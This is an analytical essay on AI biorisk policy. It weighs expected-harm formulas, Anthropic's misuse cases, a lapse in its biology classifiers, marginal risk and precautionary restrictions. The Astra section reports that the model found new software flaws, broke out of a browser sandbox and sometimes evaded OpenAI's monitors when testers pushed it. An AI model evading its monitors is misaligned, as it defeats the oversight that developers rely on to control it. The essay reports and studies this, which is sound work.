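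This criticism is convincing because the public can't check the most important evidence. Publishing detailed attack plans would be dangerous, so readers have to trust Anthropic's account of how good the plans were. An independent assessor could read them in confidence and publish only a verdict. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the outside reviewers want a similar assessment for every major model. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August risk report but did not.

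Anthropic could make some improvements without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish the scores of the seven chemists who had the model and the three who did not, without describing any weapons. It could also include a few teams without the model in the next plant-disease exercise. Anthropic could then measure the specialists' advantage and compare the result with its claim that the model removes that advantage.

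## How likely is uplift to become harm to others?

Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only part of the danger. Before a model's help can kill anyone, somebody has to want to attack, make a serious attempt, complete the steps the model can't do for them, and release something deadly. When a model is found to have crossed CB-1 or CB-2, we learn about the help it can give but very little about how likely these other conditions are.

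### Expected deaths

The whole chain fits into a short formula for the deaths that a model's help would add in an average year:

Expected yearly deaths = N × a × s × D

N is the number of people able to use the model's help, and a is the chance that each of them attempts an attack in a given year. s is the amount the model adds to an attempt's chance of success, and D is the number of deaths per successful attack.

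Suppose a million people could use a model's help with an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year. Suppose also that the help raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack kills a million people. On average, there would be one attempt a year and one extra success every thousand years, or 1,000 extra deaths a year. These values are assumptions, and the chance of an attempt and the added chance of success could each easily be ten times lower or higher.

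| | Chance that each person tries (a) | Added chance of success (s) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ten times lower | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Starting values | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both ten times higher | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |

Lightning kills roughly ten to twenty people a year in the United States, while 100,000 is more than twice the number who die on American roads each year. Someone who thought the three rows equally likely couldn't use the middle one as an estimate, because the average is 33,670 and nearly all of it comes from the bottom row. A record with no extra successes wouldn't settle the question either, because with the starting values there is a 90% chance that a whole century would pass without one.

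Developers' tests mainly inform s, and only partly. A trial can show that a model helps with one stage, but an attack needs every stage to succeed. Suppose there are five stages and a novice has a one in ten chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A model that raised the chance at one stage to nine in ten would make success nine times as likely, but the overall chance would still be only 9 in 100,000. If the model raised all five stages to nine in ten, the overall chance would be 59%. A large improvement at one stage may therefore add little to the chance of a successful attack while the other stages remain hard.

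Some of the hard stages are physical. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, points out that a person who gets a protocol for making a pathogen from a model still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. He thinks AI has not yet removed those barriers, and he wants more screening by the companies that make DNA to order. Screening could lower the chance of success without limiting people who only want to ask a model questions.

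The tests provide a little evidence about the other terms. Novices have gotten expert-level answers from models, which suggests that *N* could be large for CB-1. *D* is large for CB-2 by definition, because CB-2 covers weapons that might match COVID-19. But no test of a model can measure *a*, which depends on what people want.

The formula also treats a and s as unrelated. The true figure is lower if the people most likely to attempt an attack are the least able to use the help. It is higher if a capable model leads people who would otherwise have used a gun to try a biological attack, because the model then adds attempts as well as successes.

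Working out the formula separately for each kind of attacker makes sense. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves anthrax and state programmes for separate analysis. It recommends using numbers alongside the judgement of national security experts, partly to identify which premises the experts disagree about.

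Anthropic has tried something similar for novel weapons. According to thezvi, its August 2026 risk report gives a 1% to 10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplied together, these give a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is ten times higher, at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

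If such an event killed seven million people, about as many as COVID-19, Anthropic's range would imply between 35 and 14,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times worse than that. But these figures cover all the risk from novel weapons. Estimating how much a model adds would require subtracting the risk that would exist without it, and the published range is too wide for that to be useful.

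thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low. He would expect large nations to attempt such weapons much more often if they believed they could succeed, and he finds the chance of use "crazy low", especially for accidents. The point about accidents is a good one. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, although nobody had decided to use it.

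### Who might attempt an attack?

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment that the most likely terrorist attacker in the United States is a lone offender already living there. Al-Qaeda and ISIS still want to attack the country but are much weaker than at their peaks. The assessment's examples of lone offenders include the man who attacked a New Year's crowd in New Orleans with a truck and a 16-year-old who rammed a police car and tried to stab the officer. The people most likely to attack have been choosing methods that require no scientific knowledge.

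Anthropic cites the same assessment as saying that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". These programmes are likely to make an attempt, but they already employ specialists, so a model probably adds less to their chance of producing known weapons. It could add more to their chance of producing novel ones.

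Past attacks by groups and individuals have killed far fewer people than the million assumed above. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in salad bars at ten Oregon restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes the cult's medical laboratory as fairly sophisticated. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Neither attack used a disease that could start a pandemic, so they provide little evidence about how deadly an attack with such a disease would be. They do show that some attackers with laboratories either did not want mass death or failed to cause it.

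Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year. If each of these people works for 30 years, about 300,000 are working at any time, and together they have worked about 7.5 million years since 2001. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, one of them carried out a deadly attack in that period. That suggests each person has about a 1 in 7.5 million chance per year of carrying out such an attack, though with only one case, anything from 1 in 300 million to 1 in 1.3 million is plausible.

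This makes the assumed one in a million look a little high, at least for biologists. But people with doctorates have careers to lose, unlike many potential attackers. The estimate also leaves out attempts that failed before anyone noticed.

### Five cases from Anthropic's platform

AI companies can add evidence, since they see what people ask their models for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no company that had publicly shared such evidence before.

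| Subject | What the user wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant proposal for making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu | Help planning research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant proposal about how these viruses disable immune defences | Did not block it |
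| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Mostly did not block it |
| Toxins | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The venom researcher's stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, and the poxvirus project involved weakening a virus. The chikungunya proposal worried Anthropic more because a military research institute was going to do the work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic acted anyway because missing a real weapons programme could be disastrous.

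Anthropic could ban the accounts without determining the users' intent, because the users had disguised their locations to reach models it does not offer in their countries. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic gives the breach of its regional rules as the reason for the bans.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. A secretive scientist at a military institute may be developing a weapon, or may be working on a vaccine for soldiers and evading a regional ban, as thousands of other customers do.

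Anthropic argues that a lack of stated malice is not reassuring, because skilled attackers hide their purpose and those who state it are often amateurs. It also points out that most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Both points are reasonable, but they make it very hard to disprove the suspicion that harmless-looking requests serve a harmful purpose. If honest and disguised requests look the same, we can't work out how many attackers there are by observing more of them.

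In the same report, Anthropic describes a cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. None of the biological cases contains such clear evidence of what Claude's help was for.

The five cases also can't provide a value for a, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and doesn't say how many biologists used its models over the same period. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic thinks the cases show that researchers with links to states keep getting around its controls to do dual-use work, not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

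All five cases involve professional researchers, several with links to states. They give some support to worries about CB-2 but hardly any to worries about CB-1, which concerns people with only basic training. Anthropic might not disclose a case involving such a person if the police were still investigating, so the lack of a reported case is weak evidence that none exists.

### Eleven months without filters

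Anthropic also mistakenly gave a large group of people access to its models without biological filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages.

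Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

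Finding no attackers among 50,000 people is only mildly reassuring, because attackers may be so rare that even a group of this size would probably not include one. Even if the search would have caught every attacker, zero cases lets us say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none.

That limit is about 60 times higher than the one in a million assumed earlier. With the other values in the formula unchanged, it would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths a year. If the assumed rate is right, a group of 50,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing an attacker, so Anthropic would very probably have found none. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require finding no attackers among about three million people.

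The 133 million exchanges don't help much because they average 2,660 per person, and someone who doesn't want to attack anyone in the first conversation is unlikely to want to by the thousandth.

Misuse would be rarer among the contractors than among anonymous users, because outside vendors had vetted them, they were at work, and most presumably didn't know that the filters were off. But the vetting was often poor. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". An attacker could probably have got a job testing the model with dangerous requests.

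That makes the 378 test transcripts the obvious place for an attacker to hide. Staff read only 30 of them, so if one had come from a real attacker, there was about an 8% chance that anyone read it. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days, and Anthropic should have done it. Even then, staff would have faced the same difficulty as in the five biology cases, because a transcript shows what somebody asked but often not why.

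The gap changed Anthropic's view of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the filters were off, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The company has since raised that to low. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but it now thinks other undiscovered failures of the same kind are more likely.

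### Would a refusal change anything?

So far the formula compares a world with the model to a world without it. A restriction does less good than this comparison suggests if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. With the starting values, a perfect safeguard would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if attackers had no alternative, but only 100 if nine in ten could switch to an equally helpful model. The smaller figure reflects the model's marginal risk.

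It is sensible for one company to consider marginal risk, but dangerous for a whole industry to rely on it. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and any attacker one company refused would go to another. Each company's marginal risk is zero because its own refusals would save nobody, even though the five models together add 1,000 deaths a year. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by also assessing "absolute" risk, which it defines as the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In this example, the absolute risk is 1,000 deaths a year.

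All three companies leave room to respond to their rivals. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The requirement to stay stronger than the rival matters most, because it stops two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Google DeepMind's framework also takes marginal risk into account.

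Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do this.

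For CB-1, however, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, whatever its rivals do. This protects well against a race to the bottom, but it also means the classifiers could stay in place after they have stopped making anyone safer.

These clauses make sense if the companies care about the total harm to the public. But they don't prove that the companies do, because a paternalist rule can also become futile. For example, a company might refuse to explain month-long fasts in order to protect dieters from themselves. If every rival explained them, the refusal would protect no dieter, and the company might well drop it.

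The clauses do count against another possible reason, that the company wants no part in a killing, whatever anyone else does. Someone who refuses on principle to sell a murderer a knife would still refuse if the shop next door sold one. A company that relaxes its rules when refusing no longer helps is judging refusal by its results. We still need the threat models to tell whose safety it has in mind, and they describe attacks on other people.

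### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the most important alternative for an attacker. Their developers publish the weights, so people can run the models on their own computers, where no company can add a classifier, read the conversations or ban the user. Users can also retrain the models to refuse less, and nobody can recall copies that people have already made.

Some open-weight models need almost no retraining to answer hazardous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused very few of those in the BioTIER tests. But a model that rarely refuses may still give worse help than a restricted one. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could provide a malicious actor with "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". A marginal-risk argument depends on this claim, but the announcement did not compare Fable 5 with open-weight models or rivals' products.

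The advantage may not last, because other developers are copying Anthropic's models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a covert distillation campaign by Alibaba, which used some of the material to train its Qwen models. It describes similar campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. All four companies have published weights for some of their models.

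According to Anthropic's research, distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and it published no biology scores for the copies. Its account is a good reason to expect the gap to narrow, but it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

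The September cases show refusals both working and failing. The bird flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that help mostly clerical. In the chikungunya case, the platform that served the scientists began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic does not say how good those models' answers were. If they were nearly as good as the answers its own model could have given, Anthropic's refusal achieved very little.

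A laboratory trial could measure the difference by comparing three groups: people with only the internet, people with the internet and the best open-weight model, and people with the internet and the restricted model. The gap between the two groups with models would show how much help a refusal withholds. Developers would need to repeat the trial whenever a much better open-weight model came out. If the gap became very small, the classifier would delay an attacker only by the afternoon it takes to set up another model, while honest biologists would still lose the best tool available to them.

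## How much proof does a restriction need?

Nobody has published a trial that shows how much help attackers lose when a model refuses, so developers choose restrictions without knowing how much harm those restrictions prevent. The more a restriction burdens honest users, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Fairly weak evidence can justify sending a flagged question to a weaker model. Refusing to discuss a whole subject requires much stronger evidence, and sometimes no evidence about the model would be enough.

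### Acting before the tests are conclusive

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections as a precaution, without knowing whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. In internal tests, Opus 4 had advised novices on producing such weapons more effectively than earlier models had, according to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

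The policy then in force put the burden of proof on the company, so an inconclusive test counted in favour of restriction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed the stricter protections if it reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so for Opus 4.

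Anthropic kept the restriction narrow by aiming the new classifiers at long, start-to-finish help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's second reason was that acting early let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. That is a sensible reason for testing early, but it isn't evidence of danger. Part of the burden of this testing falls on honest users whose questions the classifiers block by mistake.

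In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader was confused about how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The two differ in what Anthropic claims to know, but users face the same classifiers either way. A company that restricts people on a suspicion should keep investigating it, and can reasonably stop once it has proved its case.

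OpenAI has done much the same. In June 2025 it warned that its next models might reach the High threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December it was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

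### What happened with Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI left these unspecified when it published the framework in April 2025 because it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it had not done so by the time it reached its conclusion about Astra.

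OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky activity. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". One large training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

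Better evidence came within weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on.

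On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity.

The precaution looks justified, since the suspicion proved correct and only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. But the case also shows that a "Critical" rating leaves much to the company's judgment. OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needs while it was preparing to release one, then judged that its own were good enough, even though, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra sometimes succeeded when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

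Proof is also unusually easy to get in cybersecurity, because testers can run an attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Nobody can ethically test whether a model can help someone make and release a novel pathogen, so a suspicion that it can may remain unresolved for years.

### A restriction without a crossed threshold

Anthropic restricted biology research with Mythos 5 even though it had judged that the model did not cross CB-2. Its CB-1 classifiers already covered known weapons, but it added much broader classifiers because it was worried about novel weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

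The CB-2 threshold therefore did not trigger the restriction. Even if Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold, it might not have added much. In GovAI's account of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's unconditional promise for chemical and biological weapons is to keep at least the protections it introduced with Opus 4. Fable 5 already had those because of CB-1. Anthropic says that whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes "less load-bearing" once the necessary safeguards are in place.

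The threshold was still somewhat useful. It defined what Anthropic's testers should look for, and because the result was close, Anthropic published a more detailed explanation. Biologists who lost access could read the reasons and dispute them. But they could not have predicted the restriction from the policy, and there was no official finding for them to overturn.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post, explains why even a developer acting in good faith may keep finding that its models have not crossed a threshold like CB-2. The developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

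Suppose that making a novel weapon takes five steps, and that a developer is 80% sure its model can replace a scarce expert at each one. If the five judgements are independent, the chance that the model can replace the experts at all five steps is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer could then honestly and correctly report that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. But a one-in-three chance that it can replace them all is surely enough to justify some restriction.

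The post proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, with triggers that developers can measure, such as how long a task takes in an uplift trial or how often a person has to correct the model. Developers would commit to the triggers in advance, which would make it harder to rationalise after seeing the results. The idea is good, but it needs better trials than Anthropic has run so far. A trigger based on time saved in the plant-disease exercise, for example, would have depended on the graders' guess about how long the work takes without AI.

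### From fixed triggers to arguments about risk

Under Anthropic's earlier policies, each capability level came with its own safeguards and a commitment to pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced much of this with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In these reports, the company argues for an overall estimate of risk based on both its models' abilities and its safeguards. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

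One reason for the change was to remove an incentive against honesty. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The Mythos 5 case suggests the new approach has helped, since Anthropic could admit the model was close to CB-2 and restrict it without having to defend a yes-or-no answer.

The change makes restrictions harder to predict. With a fixed trigger, users and rivals know in advance what will happen. An overall argument can draw on more evidence, but the company writes it when it has already seen the results and knows which model it wants to sell. GovAI's reviewers first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to think that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company wouldn't keep. They still complained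 that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### The case for acting on weak evidence

Developers rarely set out the argument for precaution in full, but it has three premises:

1. The possible harm is vast and irreversible.
2. Waiting for proof means waiting for victims.
3. A developer can undo a restriction later.

So the developer should restrict first, and loosen the rules if the evidence turns out to be reassuring.

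The claim about vast harm is true of an epidemic. It fits a chemical attack less well because the poison usually stays in one place, though the deaths are just as irreversible. CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold cover both biological and chemical weapons, but a developer can't use the possible death toll of a pandemic to justify refusing a chemistry question.

The claim about waiting for victims confuses proof that a model has a dangerous capability with proof that somebody has used it to kill people. Proving the capability may not require victims. OpenAI got good evidence about Astra in 25 days without anyone being hurt. Biologists can't test a real attack, but they can use harmless stand-ins, as Active Site did with a gene-therapy virus. A developer that restricts people because it lacks proof should therefore be looking for it. In September, Anthropic's newest automated CB-2 test dated from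 May, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*.

There may also be warnings before a catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which are common and vary widely in scale. It is much less plausible for contagious diseases, because a small release can become a large epidemic.

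A developer can lift its restrictions, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, but provisional restrictions tend to last. Anthropic said it might lift the protections on Opus 4, and instead they became the minimum for later models that it treats as CB-1. Lifting a restriction also can't reverse the harm from delay, such as the death of a patient while a researcher was waiting for an answer.

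A weaker version of the argument therefore still supports acting early against the most serious harms, provided that the developer keeps looking for better evidence and reviews the restriction when it finds some.

### How much probability is enough?

Feinberg offered a rule for this kind of decision in *Harm to Others* (1984). The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that risks it. The more useful the conduct is, the more risk a society should accept. Helping biologists with their research is very useful, and a pandemic is about as grave as harms get, so the rule doesn't settle the matter without some numbers.

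It can be written as an inequality. A restriction is worth imposing when

p × H × f > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and H is the expected yearly harm if it does. f is the share of that harm the restriction prevents, which is low if attackers can easily switch to another model. C is the yearly cost to legitimate users.

Suppose that p is 20% and that the restriction affects two million legitimate users. With its starting values, the earlier formula gave 1,000 expected deaths a year. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the order of magnitude that US agencies use, H is $10 billion a year.

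A fallback sends their flagged questions to a weaker model, which costs each of them $50 a year in lost time and prevents 10% of the harm. A total block gives them no answers about biology. It costs each of them $500 a year and prevents 12% of the harm, because attackers can't use the weaker model either.

| | Fallback | Total block |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit a year, if p is 20% | $200 million | $240 million |
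| Cost a year to legitimate users | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Lowest p that would justify it | 10% | 83% |

At a probability of 20%, the fallback is worth imposing but the block is not. The block would need a probability of 83% to be worth imposing over doing nothing.

But the developer can also use the fallback. Replacing the fallback with the block would prevent another 2% of the harm and cost another $900 million. Even if the model certainly had the capability, preventing that 2% would be worth only $200 million, so with these numbers no amount of proof about the model could justify choosing the block over the fallback.

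All of this depends heavily on H, which capability tests hardly measure. Proving that the model has the capability would raise p from 20% to 100% and make the expected benefit five times larger, but the earlier estimates of expected deaths vary ten-thousandfold, from 10 to 100,000 a year. At 10 deaths a year, the fallback would not be justified even if the model certainly had the capability. At 100,000, a one-in-1,000 chance that it had the capability would justify the fallback, and a 5% chance would justify the block as well. A test would therefore settle the question if it showed convincingly that a model lacked the capability, but most of the uncertainty would remain if it showed the opposite.

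The inequality also adds up small losses across millions of people and weighs the total against deaths. Some philosophers reject this because they think no number of minor annoyances can outweigh a life. On their view, the fallback would be easier to justify, but a block that delayed medical research would still need a defence because the delay could also lead to deaths.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

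If a harm is large enough, the inequality seems to justify a restriction however unlikely the harm is. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, or $80 million at the price above. Anyone with a frightening enough story could use the inequality to shut down a branch of science.

One reply is to demand a believable path from the model to the harm before doing any arithmetic. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger require an identifiable causal pathway and a capability that testers can measure. Another reply is that restrictions also carry a very small chance of great harm, since the next question a classifier blocks could have led to the drug that stops a natural pandemic. When the stories on both sides are equally speculative, they give no reason to restrict anyone.

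The objection does expose a weakness in how developers announce their findings. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%, and the fallback in the example above would be well justified only at the higher figure. Developers could publish a rough probability range when they activate safeguards as a precaution. The range would be partly guesswork, but so is the decision to restrict, and critics could then say which part they disagree with.

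### The cost of delayed medicine

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulation creates risks too. Strict rules for new medicines, for instance, protect some patients from dangerous drugs but keep useful drugs from others. Precaution seems to give clear advice only because people ignore some of the risks.

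This is a good objection to any developer that counts the victims of a possible attack but not the patients who might have benefited from faster research. Suppose the fallback also delays one treatment each year that will save 1,000 lives a year. A four-day delay would lead to about 11 deaths, valued at $110 million. The total cost of the fallback would rise to $210 million, more than its expected benefit of $200 million.

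Developers should include delayed medicine in C rather than abandon precaution. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes, even when nobody can assign probabilities to them, as long as regulators pay attention to the costs. Developers could do more to measure those costs. Anthropic has published the percentage by which it reduced biology fallbacks but hasn't estimated how much research the remaining fallbacks delay.

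### Who decides?

Developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release, and they have financial reasons to decide either way. A release brings in revenue, so they may be tempted to call a model safe. But calling a model too powerful for general use may attract customers' attention, and Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

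In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave very different answers about pausing within days of each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release. Anthropic had just said that it need not pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both decisions may have been right, since the companies had different models and problems, but outsiders had to rely on what each company said.

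Some critics worry more about thresholds that are too loose to stop risky models than about excessive restriction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (100 in a million) to make a weapon, or all of them. The review also objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks, although a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automates anything.

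Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic used to have a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In version 3.0 of its framework, it kept only a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. But it added a threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, which it believes several of its past models would have met.

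thezvi now takes such documents seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, he expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule, especially when a release is pending.

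A company that loosens a threshold just before a release invites suspicion that it chose the threshold to suit the model. It could avoid this by applying looser thresholds only to models it has not yet started testing. Tighter thresholds could take effect at once, but the company should still explain them to users who lose something as a result.

### What an outside reviewer can find

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, showed in May 2026 what outside review can add. It examined one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The section was not about biological weapons, so METR's findings are not evidence about the biology restrictions.

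METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answers, and unhelpfully framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

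METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. If it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

A reviewer can therefore reject a company's argument without rejecting its conclusion. This would be valuable in biology, where the public can't see much of the evidence. A reviewer with confidential access might find that a restriction is justified but that the company has given poor reasons for it, or that the model is dangerous but a less burdensome safeguard would work as well. To judge this, the reviewer would need the company's estimates of how likely the model is to have the capability and how much the restriction would hinder legitimate users. Anthropic could ask its safety staff about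 the capability and its biologist customers about the effect on their work.
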